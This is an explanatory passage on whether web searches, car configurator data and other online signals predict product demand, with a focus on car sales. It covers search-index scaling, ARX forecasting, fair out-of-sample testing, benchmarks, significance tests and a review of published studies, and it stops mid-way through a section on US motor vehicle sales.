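# Web searches, car configurator visits and other online activity as leading indicators of product demand

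## What are these signals, and why might they come before a purchase?

A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to move before the quantity being forecast. Building permits, for example, tend to rise before the number of finished houses does. Since the late 2000s, economists and manufacturers have tried to use online activity as a leading indicator, forecasting sales of cars, games, films and other goods from what people search for, which sites they visit and what they post. People think about many purchases before making them, and they do much of their research online, where websites log it.

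*Forecasting new product diffusion using both patent citation and web search traffic* sets out the five stages of a standard model in consumer research: awareness of a problem, information search, evaluation of alternatives, the decision to purchase, and post-purchase behaviour. Information search comes two stages before the decision, so its traces should appear earlier too. How much earlier depends on how long people deliberate. A car buyer may leave traces for months, while someone who buys a chocolate bar probably leaves none. *Searching Choices*, a paper on decision-making and search data, argues that for some behaviour, search data only measure what is already happening before the official figures come out, while for slower decisions they can anticipate what people do later.

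Wu and Brynjolfsson (2015), in *How Google Searches Foreshadow Housing Prices and Sales*, argue that searches, unlike many market transactions and surveys, involve no strategic signalling. Survey respondents may want to make a good impression on the interviewer, but people typing a query mostly want the answer. That seems right, though a sincere query can still come from someone who will never buy.

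### The kinds of signal

Researchers use web searches far more than any other online signal. *Demand forecasting with user-generated online information* (Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes, 2018) reviews 61 forecasting studies, of which 87% used search data, 15% used social networks, 5% used reviews and 5% used forums or blogs. The search company holds the log, and outsiders usually see only a summary of it. Each entry is one query, such as the name of a car model. It is hard to tell how close a query is to a purchase, because a future buyer, a current owner or a fan can type the same words. Search data also miss people who ask elsewhere. The German inspection company TÜV NORD (2026) reports that 13% of car buyers used an AI tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini for their last purchase.

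The seller holds the log of its own site's traffic, measured in visits or page views. These visitors have already chosen a brand to look at, though some only want to book a service or look for a job. This log matters particularly to carmakers. *Automobile demand forecasting* (Nahrendorf, Minner and colleagues, 2025), which uses the order data of a German premium manufacturer, points out that such firms sell mainly through dealers and so see little of what customers actually do.

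A configurator is a web tool with which a visitor specifies a product, usually a car, by choosing the model, engine, colour and options. The manufacturer holds the data. A completed configuration records a whole specification, much like an order form, so it is probably the closest to a purchase of all the signals here. But visitors can also configure cars they cannot afford. In *Influence of Car Configurator Webpage Data from Automotive Manufacturers on Car Sales*, García Sánchez, Vilasís Cardona and Lerma Martín (2022) used data from the Spanish carmaker SEAT and counted only users who had completed the full process. They warn that even then the tool requires no commitment, and it is difficult to tell people with a real interest in buying from other visitors.

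Shops and review sites hold reviews, and one unit is a text with a rating. The reviewer has normally bought the product already, so a review can lead only other people's purchases. Forum operators hold forum posts, which the public can often read and which come from both would-be buyers asking questions and owners answering them. Social media platforms hold data in which one unit is a share, a like, a comment or a mention. These take almost no effort and may be far from any purchase. Some are also reactions to advertising, and *Investigation of Social Media Metrics (2025)* treats the Facebook metrics that paid advertising generates as a separate group.

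### Demand and the figures that stand in for it

Demand is the quantity that customers would buy at the current price if they could get it. Nobody observes it directly, so forecasters use stand-ins. For cars, these are usually orders (a customer or dealer commits to a car), sales (the seller hands over or invoices the car) and registrations (an authority records the car for use on the road).

Stock limits are one reason these figures differ from demand. Suppose 120 customers want a certain model this month, but dealers have only 100 of them. Sales come to 100, which understates demand by 20. Of the other 20 customers, some wait, some buy a different car and some give up. If ten of them get their cars next month, next month's sales include ten units of this month's demand. Nahrendorf and colleagues forecast orders, which avoids part of this problem. They also included the number of backorders,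 meaning orders still waiting for a car, in their model as a proxy for unmet demand. But orders can also differ from customer demand, since a dealer may order cars just to fill a showroom.

Delivery delays can put months between a buyer's decision and the car's registration. Deutsche Automobil Treuhand (DAT), a German company that collects data on the car market, reported that new registrations in January 2026 were 7% lower than a year before. In *E-Mobilität zwischen Stabilisierung und Wachstumshoffnungen* (2026), DAT adds that dealers still deliver some of the previous year's orders in January. A January registration can therefore reflect a decision made in the autumn.

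Academic studies often use registrations anyway, because authorities publish them for every brand. *Does Online Search Predict Sales?* (von Graevenitz, Helmers and colleagues, 2016) uses them for Germany and the UK. Its British figures come from records of the MOT, a roadworthiness test that a car first takes three years after its sale, so the series stops in 2011. Registrations also combine private buyers with commercial ones, and a manager ordering forty company cars browses differently from a family ordering one. About two thirds of new German registrations are commercial, according to DAT's *Schwerpunkt Flotte und Fuhrpark* (2026).

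### One car purchase from first search to registration

Take a private buyer in Germany who orders an electric car from the factory. The dates below are invented, with delays that seem plausible.

| Date | Step | Weeks since first search | Who has a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Searches for electric family cars | 0 | Search company |
| 30 January | Reads reviews and visits three makers' sites | 3 | Review sites, the three makers |
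| 20 February | Completes a configuration | 6 | The maker |
| 13 March | Takes a test drive, then discusses price and finance | 9 | The dealer |
| 27 March | Signs the order | 11 | Dealer and maker |
| 12 June | Receives and registers the car | 22 | Registration authority |
| 26 June | Searches for how to connect a phone to the car | 24 | Search company |

The configuration comes five weeks before the order and sixteen weeks before the registration. The lead is therefore longer when forecasters measure demand by registrations instead of orders, but the extra eleven weeks are just the time the factory and the dealer need to deliver the car. Nahrendorf and colleagues attribute the lag between online interest and the order to test drives, negotiations with dealers and financing. The sixteen-week lead is also consistent with García Sánchez and colleagues' finding that configurator visits at SEAT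 correlated most strongly with registrations one to six months later.

In the last row the same buyer searches again, and this search does not precede a purchase at all.

The delay varies between buyers. Someone who picks a car from the dealer's stock could register it within a week or two of deciding. Combining thousands of purchases hides these individual differences, but searches can still rise before registrations overall. Von Graevenitz and colleagues plotted both for Volkswagen, BMW and Toyota and saw that searches generally peaked before registrations did.

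The delay can also change for everyone at once. In January 2026 the German government presented a subsidy for private buyers of electric cars, with online applications expected to open in May. DAT (2026) surveyed people planning to buy a car. Half of those planning to buy a new one had looked into electric cars more closely than before, but for most of the people surveyed, the subsidy had not led to more buying, because people were waiting until they could apply. A forecaster who saw the extra interest and assumed the usual delay would have expected those sales too early.

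### Forecast origin, horizon, aggregation level and benchmark

The forecast origin is the date on which someone makes a forecast, and the horizon is the time from that date to the period being forecast. A signal's usefulness depends on what else the forecaster knows at the origin. If a forecaster predicts June's registrations on 28 February, the horizon is about four months. By that date the buyer in the table has searched and completed a configuration but has not ordered, so the online data contain information that the order book lacks. If the origin is 31 March instead, the order book already contains the buyer's order, and the configuration adds little about this person.

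Nahrendorf and colleagues chose a horizon of six months because it matched the manufacturer's planning cycle and left enough time to coordinate with suppliers.

A nowcast is an estimate of the current period made before the official figure comes out. Varian, then Google's chief economist, and Choi give a car example in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends* (2009). The official figure for March car sales appears about halfway through April, but data on searches related to car shopping are available during March, so they may help to estimate the March figure weeks early. This can help an economist who is waiting for statistics, but it is much less useful to a factory that has to decide now what to build in summer. Schaer and colleagues raise the same objection, since most business decisions need a forecast with some lead time. They found that 39% of the studies they reviewed used nowcasting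 models.

The aggregation level is how finely the forecaster divides demand. In the data of Nahrendorf and colleagues, orders for the whole brand form one monthly series. Dividing them by country or region gives 23 series, dividing these by product line gives 412, and dividing those by product type, which is roughly a single variant, gives 4,386. Chance differences between customers partly cancel out in a large total but remain visible in a small one, and the researchers classed almost 80% of the series at the finest level as erratic. Signals also differ in their level of detail, since a completed configuration specifies which engine the person wants and a search for a brand name does not.

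A benchmark is a simple forecast, usually from past sales alone, that a model with online data must beat. The simplest is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. If a dealer sold 100 cars in May, the naive forecast for June is 100. *What Can Search Predict?* (Goel, 2009) illustrates why benchmarks matter with the weather in Cold Bay, Alaska. Cold Bay has only about ten sunny days a year, so a model that predicts whether it will be cloudy there with 97% accuracy is only about as accurate as forecasting clouds every day.

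### How a search index is computed

Most of the search data in this field come from Google Trends, a free service that publishes an index and no counts. (Baidu, the Chinese search engine, does provide absolute numbers, as Schaer and colleagues note.) Google describes the calculation in its help pages. It takes a sample of searches, divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, and then scales the results to a range from 0 to 100. For a single term, this amounts to:

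index = 100 × (the term's share of all searches in this period ÷ its highest share in any period shown)

If people search for a product 200 times in one month, out of 1,000,000 total searches, and 240 times the next month, out of 1,500,000, its share of searches falls from 0.020% to 0.016%. On an index that sets the highest share to 100, the first month scores 100 and the second scores 100 × 0.016 ÷ 0.020 = 80. The index falls by 20% even though searches for the product rise by 20%, because total searches rise by 50%. A falling index can therefore mean that people have lost interest in the product or that they are searching more for other things.

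The point set to 100 also depends on the date range. If the product gets 400 out of 1,000,000 searches in a third month, a share of 0.040%, that month becomes the new 100. The first two months drop from 100 and 80 to 50 and 40, although their search shares haven't changed. In an exercise in Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends*, lengthening the period from one year to five moves the peak for the topic of veganism to another date. The ratio between the first two months stays the same, so changes over time within one download are still meaningful.

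Comparing products takes more care. France and Shi (2017) point out in *Aggregating Google Trends* that values are comparable only within one query and that Google rounds them to whole numbers. If one brand scores 100 and another scores 1, the 1 could stand for anything between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first brand could be getting anywhere from 66 to 201 times as many searches. If both brands score 50, the error is only about 2%. Von Graevenitz and colleagues put all their car models on one scale by downloading the data for each model together with the same reference term.

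Google excludes repeated searches by the same person within a short time and searches that its own products, such as AI Mode, make internally. Terms that few people search for appear as 0. This rule matters a great deal for single products. Von Graevenitz and colleagues had registrations for 486 car model names in Germany but could get no search data for 182 of them. The sampling and the random noise that Google adds to protect privacy also make the index slightly unstable.

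### Correlation and incremental predictive value

A signal that rises and falls closely with sales may not improve a sales forecast. Sales usually resemble their own recent past, so a forecaster who has last month's figure already knows a lot about the next one. The useful measure is the signal's incremental predictive value, which is the accuracy it adds to a good forecast made without it.

The clearest early example comes from influenza. Teams at Yahoo and Google had found that searches for flu-related terms followed the flu levels reported by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), with a correlation of around 0.95. In *The Future is Yesterday* (2009), Yahoo researcher Sharad Goel then asked how well he could predict flu levels without searches. He takes the week of 15 to 21 March as an example. The CDC needs one to two weeks to publish its figures, so a few days after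 that week ends, its latest reports cover 1 to 7 March and 8 to 14 March. Those two reports predicted flu in the week of 15 to 21 March slightly better than searches from that week did. A model with both kinds of data was only slightly better than one with past reports alone.

A search index can correlate strongly with sales and still add nothing to a forecast. Suppose this month's sales have a correlation of 0.9 with last month's, and the index also has a correlation of 0.9 with last month's sales, perhaps because recent buyers look up their new product. If the index has no other link to this month's sales, the two will still have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But the index would not improve a linear forecast that already includes last month's sales, because everything it has in common with this month's sales comes through last month's. A shared season or trend can have the same effect.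 Ice cream searches and ice cream sales both rise in summer, but a forecast from past sales can allow for summer without the searches.

In car data, too, a closer link between online activity and orders does not necessarily mean a larger gain in forecast accuracy. In the study by Nahrendorf and colleagues, configurator visits explained about 47% of the variance in orders for product lines but only 30% for product types. Yet adding online data to the same forecasting model improved accuracy no more for product lines than for product types.

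A signal with a high correlation can still be useful. Goel and four colleagues at Yahoo later used searches to forecast films' opening-weekend revenue, video games' first-month sales and songs' chart positions. Searches alone predicted all three, but models built on other public data often did better, and combining the two generally improved the forecasts modestly. They concluded that the appeal of search data may be that it is cheap, immediate and available for almost any subject, which matters most where a good benchmark is hard to build. A product that has just gone on sale, for example, has no past sales to forecast from.

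## How is it tested whether a signal improves a forecast?

For a product with a sales history, a forecaster can measure how much a signal improves forecasts by making the same forecasts with and without it and comparing the errors. The main difficulty is keeping the comparison fair. A signal will look more useful than it is if the forecasts that include it use information nobody had at the time, or if the forecasts without it come from a poor model.

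### The ARX model and its lags

The most common model for the forecast with the signal is the ARX model, a regression of sales on their own past values (the AR part, for autoregressive) and on past values of an outside variable (the X). In the form that Schaer and colleagues use, it is:

y(t) = a + b₁y(t−1) + … + bₘy(t−m) + c₁x(t−1) + … + cₖx(t−k) + e(t)

Here y(t) is sales in period t, x(t) is the online signal in that period, and e(t) is the part of sales the model doesn't explain. The number subtracted from t is the lag, so in monthly data x(t−3) is the signal three months earlier. Dropping all the x terms and estimating the rest again gives the AR model, which forecasts sales without the signal.

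Suppose a dealer group wants to forecast its orders three months ahead, and regression on its past data gives this equation:

orders = 20 + 0.6 × (orders three months earlier) + 0.5 × (search index three months earlier)

In March the group took 100 orders and the index stood at 60, so the forecast for June is 20 + 60 + 30 = 110. An AR model fitted to the same data might be 25 + 0.7 × (orders three months earlier), which gives 95.

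Shared trends and seasons can make two unrelated series fit each other well, so the forecaster has to deal with them before estimating anything. Schaer and colleagues therefore ran statistical tests for trends and seasonal patterns and, if the results showed this was needed, replaced the levels of a series with its changes.

The researcher must then choose which lags to include. Some researchers pick one or two by judgement, and others compare many versions of the model with an information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises each extra coefficient. Six possible lags of sales and six of searches already allow 4,096 versions. In an experiment on online videos, Schaer and colleagues had up to 297 coefficients to estimate from only 24 observations. With so few observations, an ordinary regression can fit the past perfectly and still forecast badly, a problem called overfitting.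 Schaer and colleagues instead used the lasso, a regression with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. The penalty reduces the coefficients of uninformative variables to exactly zero, which also selects the lags.

### Holding out data and rolling the origin forward

Adding a variable to an ordinary regression never worsens its fit to the data used to estimate it, even if the variable is random noise. A fair test therefore needs data that were not used in the estimation. The simplest way is to estimate the model on data up to one date and forecast everything after it. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that for a single series this gives only one forecast at each horizon, and that the result may depend on what happened to follow that date, such as the Christmas season.

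A rolling-origin test repeats the forecast from successive dates, each time using only the data available by then. The dealer group's test might begin like this, with invented numbers:

| Forecast origin | Month forecast | Actual orders | ARX forecast | ARX error | Naive forecast | Naive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | June | 106 | 110 | 4 | 100 | 6 |
| 30 April | July | 98 | 103 | 5 | 104 | 6 |
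| 31 May | August | 90 | 99 | 9 | 95 | 5 |
| 30 June | September | 112 | 108 | 4 | 106 | 6 |

The group can re-estimate its equation at each origin, using either an expanding window, which includes all the data so far, or a rolling window, which includes only the latest three years, for example, and drops the oldest months as it moves forward. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend the expanding window for short series. A rolling window adapts faster if the link between searches and orders changes, but each estimate uses fewer months of data.

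Machine learning researchers often split their data at random instead, training on some months and testing on the others. With time series, a model can then learn from September to "forecast" the previous June. Hewamalage and colleagues accept random splits for pure AR models that have captured all the patterns in the series, but only if the model has no outside variables. The exception therefore does not apply to an ARX model, which includes them.

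### Leaks of future information

On 31 March, the dealer group has search data up to March. Its forecast for June can use the March index, at lag three, but not the April or May index. A forecast made h periods ahead can use the signal only at lags of h or more. Lagged sales are easier to handle, because an AR model can forecast April's orders, use that figure to forecast May's, and use both to forecast June's. The ARX equation does not forecast the search index, so it cannot supply the missing April and May values.

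A researcher testing a forecast years later has the whole search index on file and can easily include values that were not available when the forecast would have been made. According to Schaer and colleagues, two studies used such values. D'Amuri and Marcucci (2017) forecast US unemployment 12 months ahead but used search data at lags of no more than four months. Barreira and colleagues (2013) indicated that their 36-month forecasts, which included car sales in several countries, used future values. *Online supplement* (Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes, 2018) lists the car sales forecasts with a maximum search lag of zero and an error reduction of up to 8.2%. Forecasters could not have achieved that reduction at the time, because it depends on data about searches made three years later.

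In five other studies, four of them about tourism, the reviewers could not tell which search or blog data were treated as known when the forecast was made. For example, Li and colleagues (2017) forecast tourist arrivals in Beijing four weeks ahead with five weekly lags of search data. Only the fourth and fifth lags would have been available when the forecast was made. The study reports an error reduction of up to 37%.

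A model can legitimately use lags shorter than the forecast horizon if the signal is forecast first. *Forecasting demand with internet searches and (social media shares)*, a set of slides by Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes (2016), gives the example of Du and colleagues (2015), who forecast search traffic 24 steps ahead and then put those forecasts into their sales model. In the same slides, Schaer and colleagues assumed that Fantazzini and Toktamysova (2015) used true future searches to forecast German car sales 24 months ahead. The later review does not repeat this, and the supplement lists vector autoregressions among Fantazzini and Toktamysova's best models. These models have one equation for each variable and can forecast searches and sales together, so using short lags at a long horizon does not prove that future data leaked into the forecast.

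Forecasting the signal adds a second source of error, which a fair test has to include. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) addresses the same problem in electricity demand by testing models with both exact future values of the outside variables and noisy forecasts of them. A search-based model that does well only with the exact values would not help a planner, who doesn't have those values when making the forecast.

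Other leaks come from preparing the data. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against smoothing or normalising a whole series before splitting it, because the early values then contain traces of the later ones. Google's scaling has this effect when a researcher downloads ten years of the index at once and the peak falls in the last year, since all the earlier values then depend on that peak. The rounding can do harm, because an index that stays at 2 or 3 for nine years has lost most of its variation. The scaling itself does no harm in an ordinary regression, where halving the index doubles its coefficient.

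Historical data may also have changed over time. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for reconstructing them as they stood at the time of the decision, without later revisions. This is hard to do with an old search index because Google keeps drawing new samples. Schaer and colleagues report that when Li (2016) repeated an experiment by Choi and Varian with newly downloaded data, the out-of-sample forecasts were different.

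A newer kind of leak affects forecasting models pretrained on huge collections of time series. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on the world's stock indices through 2020. The model has learned the COVID-19 crash and can use it to "forecast" a related series for the same months, even if that series was not in its training data. The same would apply to car registrations in 2020. Testing such a model, with or without search data, requires a test period later than anything in the training data.

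### Which benchmarks the signal has to beat

The AR model is a necessary benchmark because it differs from the ARX model only in lacking the signal, but it may be a weak one. In the dealer example, June's orders came to 106, so the ARX forecast was off by 4 and the AR forecast by 11. The search index looks very valuable when the ARX forecast is compared with the AR forecast, but less so when it is compared with the naive forecast, which was off by only 6.

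Sound tests therefore also include other standard forecasting methods. Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the sales level and moves it part of the way towards each new figure. If the level is 90, new sales are 100 and the weight on new sales is 0.3, the level becomes 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 90 = 93, which is also the forecast. Some versions also account for trend and seasonality. ARIMA models extend the AR model. They can work with changes in sales instead of levels and can also use past forecast errors. For seasonal products, Hewamalage and colleagues recommend at least a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same season the year before.

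If sales follow a random walk, meaning that each month's sales equal last month's plus a random change that averages zero, the naive forecast is the best possible one, and any model that beats it does so by luck. Hewamalage and colleagues show that rolling naive forecasts can also look accurate on a chart, because they follow the actual line closely, one step late, and viewers notice the small horizontal gap instead of the vertical gap that measures the error. A chart on which a search-based forecast tracks sales is therefore weak evidence that the search data improves the forecast.

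Schaer and colleagues found that most studies compared their model with an autoregressive (AR) version, which forecasts from past values, but often left out the naive forecast and exponential smoothing. Leaving these out can change the conclusion. When they re-ran Choi and Varian's forecast for US motor vehicles and parts, exponential smoothing beat the model with search data.

This standard may be somewhat harsh on the signal. Exponential smoothing could beat an ARX model because it handles past sales better, and adding the search index might have improved it further. Schaer and colleagues acknowledge that they could have added online data to their exponential smoothing and ARIMA models too, although selecting variables automatically is harder there. One way around the problem is an encompassing test. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, describes this as examining whether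 one forecast already contains all the useful information in another. The forecaster can regress actual sales on both forecasts. A weight near zero on the ARX forecast means that it adds nothing to exponential smoothing, while a clearly positive weight means that a combination of the two could do better than exponential smoothing alone, even though the ARX model is less accurate on its own.

### Measuring the error

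The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction:

MAE = (|y₁ − f₁| + |y₂ − f₂| + … + |yₙ − fₙ|) ÷ n

where y is the actual figure and f the forecast. In the dealer group's table, the ARX model has an MAE of (4 + 5 + 9 + 4) ÷ 4 = 5.5 orders and the naive forecast one of 5.75. Many studies also use the root mean squared error, which squares the misses before averaging and takes the square root afterwards, so that one large miss counts for more than several small ones.

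The mean absolute error (MAE) is in units of the product, so a researcher cannot sensibly average it over a model that sells 5,000 cars a month and another that sells 20. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) avoids this problem by dividing each error by the actual figure, but it works poorly when sales are small. If a dealer forecasts three sales of a rare variant and sells one, the error is 200%, and if the dealer sells none, it is undefined.

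Dividing the model's MAE by the benchmark's MAE for the same product avoids this in most cases. The dealer group's ratio is 5.5 ÷ 5.75 = 0.96, which means that the ARX model's error is 4% lower. To summarise many products, Schaer and colleagues use the average relative mean absolute error (AvgRelMAE), which multiplies the n ratios together and takes the n-th root, giving their geometric mean:

AvgRelMAE = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n), where r = MAE of the model ÷ MAE of the benchmark

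The arithmetic mean would be misleading here. Suppose the search-based model lowers the MAE from 10 to 8 for one car, a ratio of 0.8, and raises it from 8 to 10 for another, a ratio of 1.25. The geometric mean is √(0.8 × 1.25) = 1.0, a tie, but the arithmetic mean is 1.025, which makes the search-based model seem 2.5% worse. If the researcher instead divides the benchmark's MAE by the search-based model's, the ratios become 1.25 and 0.8. Their arithmetic mean is still 1.025, but now the benchmark seems 2.5% worse.

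The AvgRelMAE gives every product the same weight, however many units it sells. The average could improve and a manufacturer still lose money if forecasts get better only for rare variants and worse for its best-selling model.

### Whether the difference could be chance

In the dealer group's table, the ARX model is more accurate in three months out of four, but its average advantage is only a quarter of an order, and in August it is worse by four orders. Four more months could easily reverse the result. Significance tests estimate how likely such a difference would be if the two methods were equally good.

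The most common test comes from *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1994). For each period, the forecaster subtracts one method's loss, such as its squared or absolute error, from the other's. The test statistic is the average of these differences divided by its estimated standard error. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic, and in a large sample a value beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

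The standard error is the difficult part. Forecasts for June and July, made three months ahead, both miss whatever unexpected happens in May and June, so their errors tend to be similar. Twenty-four such forecasts contain less information than twenty-four independent ones. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) sets out the usual remedy, which includes the correlation between neighbouring loss differences in the standard error and then multiplies the statistic by a correction for small samples:

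√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1) ÷ n) ÷ n]

where n is the number of forecasts and h the horizon. With 24 monthly forecasts, the correction is 0.98 at a horizon of one month but 0.77 at six months, so a statistic of 2.2 shrinks to about 1.7 and is no longer significant. In small samples the method can fail altogether. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that at longer horizons the estimated variance is frequently negative, which makes the statistic impossible to compute.

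Two methods can differ in accuracy even when the test finds no significant difference. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared two groups of neural networks with the naive forecast for the US stock index S&P 500. The naive forecast had the smaller error over 966 trading days, but the test statistics of 1.35 and 1.15 were not significant, and the study concludes that the test lacked the power to show any meaningful difference. Most sales studies have far fewer than 966 periods. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) shows that the errors of naive benchmarks can be so strongly correlated over time that the test fails to detect a better model. A search index can therefore have some value without passing the test, especially in a short monthly series.

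The usual critical values may not apply when an ARX model is compared with an AR model. The AR model is the ARX model with the search coefficients set to zero, so if searches are useless, the two produce almost the same forecasts, and both the average difference and its standard error approach zero. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, solve this by adding a random disturbance to both parts of the statistic. Some other tests adjust for the noise that comes from estimating extra coefficients, and these can favour the larger model even when its actual forecasts were worse. In a study of exchange rates by Bulut (2017), according to Schaer and colleagues, no model with search data had a smaller squared error than the naive forecast, yet the search models were significantly better according to the test. When the two disagree, a company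 should probably rely on the error measure, because it has to bear the consequences of the actual errors.

Giacomini and White's test (2006) compares forecasting methods as people use them, including the errors from estimating coefficients on a limited window of data. A conditional version tests whether information available when the forecast is made predicts which method will do better next. For example, search data might help only in the months after a government announces a subsidy, which the conditional test could detect even if an average over all months hid it.

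When there are many products, Schaer and colleagues use the Friedman and Nemenyi tests. For each product, the researcher ranks the methods from most to least accurate. The Friedman test checks whether the methods' average ranks differ more than chance would explain, and the Nemenyi test gives how far apart two methods' average ranks must be for the difference to be statistically significant. With five methods, that gap at the 5% level is about 0.79 ranks for 60 products and about 1.58 for 15. Ranks don't reflect the size of the errors, so a method that is slightly more accurate on 40 products and much less accurate on 20 still ranks higher overall.

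### Granger causality

Many studies of online signals report a test of Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. Searches Granger-cause sales if past searches improve the prediction of sales beyond what past sales already allow. In the usual version, the researcher estimates the AR and ARX models on the whole sample and tests whether all the search coefficients could be zero:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) ÷ k] ÷ [S₂ ÷ (n − m − k − 1)]

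S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared errors of the AR and ARX models, n is the number of observations, and m and k are the numbers of sales lags and search lags. A large F means the search lags reduce the error by more than chance would.

Despite its name, the Granger causality test does not establish causation. Suppose a carmaker announces in March that it will cut prices in April. People search for the car in March and buy it in April. Searches then Granger-cause sales, but the price cut caused both, and getting more people to search for the car would not help the carmaker. The test can also succeed in both directions, with searches helping to predict sales and past sales helping to predict searches.

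Passing the F-test also does not show that a forecast would be useful. With 1,000 observations and one lag of each variable, a search index that reduces the sum of squared errors by 1% gives an F of about 10, far above the 5% significance threshold of roughly 3.9, but it reduces the typical error by only 0.5%. The usual test also covers only forecasts one period ahead, and it compares the model that includes the signal (ARX) only with the same model without it (AR). If the significant lag is one month and the factory plans six months ahead, the planner cannot use the signal.

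In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), Diebold argues that the Diebold–Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, and that simpler and more compelling full-sample procedures exist for comparing models. He considers it largely false that holding out data is the best insurance against overfitting, though he grants that it may be useful for learning how well methods have predicted in the past. An economist who wants to know whether searches and sales are related at all may therefore prefer the Granger test, which uses every observation. A rolling-origin test is more informative for a manufacturer deciding whether to pay for a signal, because it measures the size of the forecast errors.

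*Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) combines the two approaches. It makes rolling forecasts of COVID-19 indicators from searches and of searches from the indicators, using 1,919 days of data and windows of 400 observations. Applied to sales, this design would test whether searches predict purchases better than purchases predict searches, using data outside the estimation window.

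### Choosing keywords

Before running any of these tests, researchers have to decide which searches to count. Schaer and colleagues found that many pick a few obvious terms, such as the brand or product name. Others try to isolate searches by likely buyers. Hu and colleagues (2014) excluded queries containing words like "repair" from their car searches, and von Graevenitz and colleagues used searches for scrappage subsidies, which people are likely to make before buying a new car. Google's ready-made categories save this work, but researchers cannot see which queries they contain.

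A third approach is to have a computer search millions of search terms for those that correlate best with sales. Some will always correlate well, even if only by chance. If a researcher tests 100 irrelevant keywords at the 5% level, about five will appear significant, and if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Over 24 months, the best of a million random series would typically have a correlation of around 0.8 with sales.

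Holding out data protects against chance matches only if the keywords are chosen using data from before the test period. A researcher who picks the ten best keywords on the full ten years and then runs a careful rolling-origin test has already used the test data, because the keywords were picked partly for matching the test years. The selection has to be repeated at each origin, using only the data available by then. Even with this precaution, someone who tries fifty versions of the whole procedure and reports the best one loses the protection. White (2000) and Hansen (2005) developed tests for this situation that compare the best of many models with how well the best of as many useless models would do by luck. *Forecasting* describes these tests as a reality check on "data snooping".

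Asking people for search terms may work better than looking for terms that correlate with past sales. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2016) had more than 500 people write down five terms that came to mind when they saw a given word. Schaer and colleagues report that forecasts kept improving as the researchers added more of these terms, up to 20, but got worse as they added more terms from Google's correlation tool. One likely reason is that people suggest words for their meaning, so chance correlations with past sales don't affect the choice. Surveying people would be expensive for a firm with hundreds of products, though.

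### What 61 studies did

The table shows what share of the studies reviewed by Schaer and colleagues followed these practices. It gives figures for all 61 studies, which also cover subjects such as unemployment, share prices, influenza and tourism, and separately for the 14 studies of consumer goods.

| | All 61 studies | 14 on consumer goods |
|---|---|---|
| Reported improvements | 95% | 93% |
| Held out data | 93% | 93% |
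| Used a rolling origin or cross-validation | 89% | 86% |
| Tested more than one series | 46% | 93% |
| Tested for statistical significance | 34% | 36% |
| Forecast several steps ahead | 31% | 29% |
| Used adequate benchmarks | 18% | 21% |

These figures come from the 2018 working paper. *Business forecasting with online buzz*, Schaer's 2019 doctoral thesis, contains the same figures in the chapter that appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. The abstract of Schaer and colleagues' journal article still lists the lack of adequate benchmarks as a weakness of many studies.

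Nearly all the researchers held out data, so the main weakness is what they compared their models with. Fifty-eight studies reported improvements and 11 used adequate benchmarks, so at least 47 of the positive results came from studies without an adequate benchmark. Some of these studies had no benchmark, and others compared only models that included online data. Cui and colleagues (2017) improved on the sales forecast of an online clothing company, but the reviewers found too little information to judge whether the company's forecast was any good. The 47 results may still be right, but readers cannot tell whether the online data would have improved on a method that any forecasting department can run for free.

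Some of the positive conclusions are also generous. Bangwayo-Skeete and Skeete (2015) studied Caribbean tourism and found that the model with search data beat the benchmark for only one third of the destinations. They still favoured search data because it did at least as well in 77% of cases. The supplement to the review lists the largest error reduction in each study, across all series and horizons. In consumer goods these maximums range from 1.9% to 77.2% and are not typical gains.

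Publication bias could make the literature look better still. If researchers are more likely to write up a signal that works, and journals are more likely to accept it, published studies will overstate how often signals work. Suppose 100 teams each test a useless signal with a 5% chance of a false success. About five will find an improvement, and if only those five publish, every published study will report a success. The review covers only published studies, so it cannot show how much of this has happened. The share of positive studies could also be as high as 95% because online data often do beat a weak benchmark. But a share that high, together with so few adequate benchmarks, is a reason to give less weight to the number of positive studies and look at the best-designed ones individually.

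Registering forecasts before the outcome exists would help with several of these problems. *TS-Arena* (2025) is a live platform that does this, mainly to prevent leaks in tests of pre-trained models. A carmaker could do the same internally by saving its forecasts with and without configurator data every month and comparing their accuracy a year later. Nobody could then choose keywords after seeing the results, use search data from after the forecast date or leave out months when the forecasts did badly.

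## Do searches predict the sales of a whole market or a brand?

Search data should predict sales best for whole markets. So many people search for cars that Google rarely hides the figures, and random differences between buyers largely cancel out in a national total. The best-known forecast of this kind predicts sales at US motor vehicle and parts dealers, and later researchers have re-tested it with other benchmarks, years and countries.

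### US motor vehicle sales

The US Census Bureau surveys these dealers every month and publishes a first sales figure two weeks after the month ends. In the 2012 version of *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, Varian and Choi forecast the logarithm of this figure. Their benchmark uses only sales one month and twelve months earlier. The model with search data adds two of Google's ready-made categories, "Trucks & SUVs" and "Automotive Insurance". Estimated on data from January 2004 to July 2011, it is:

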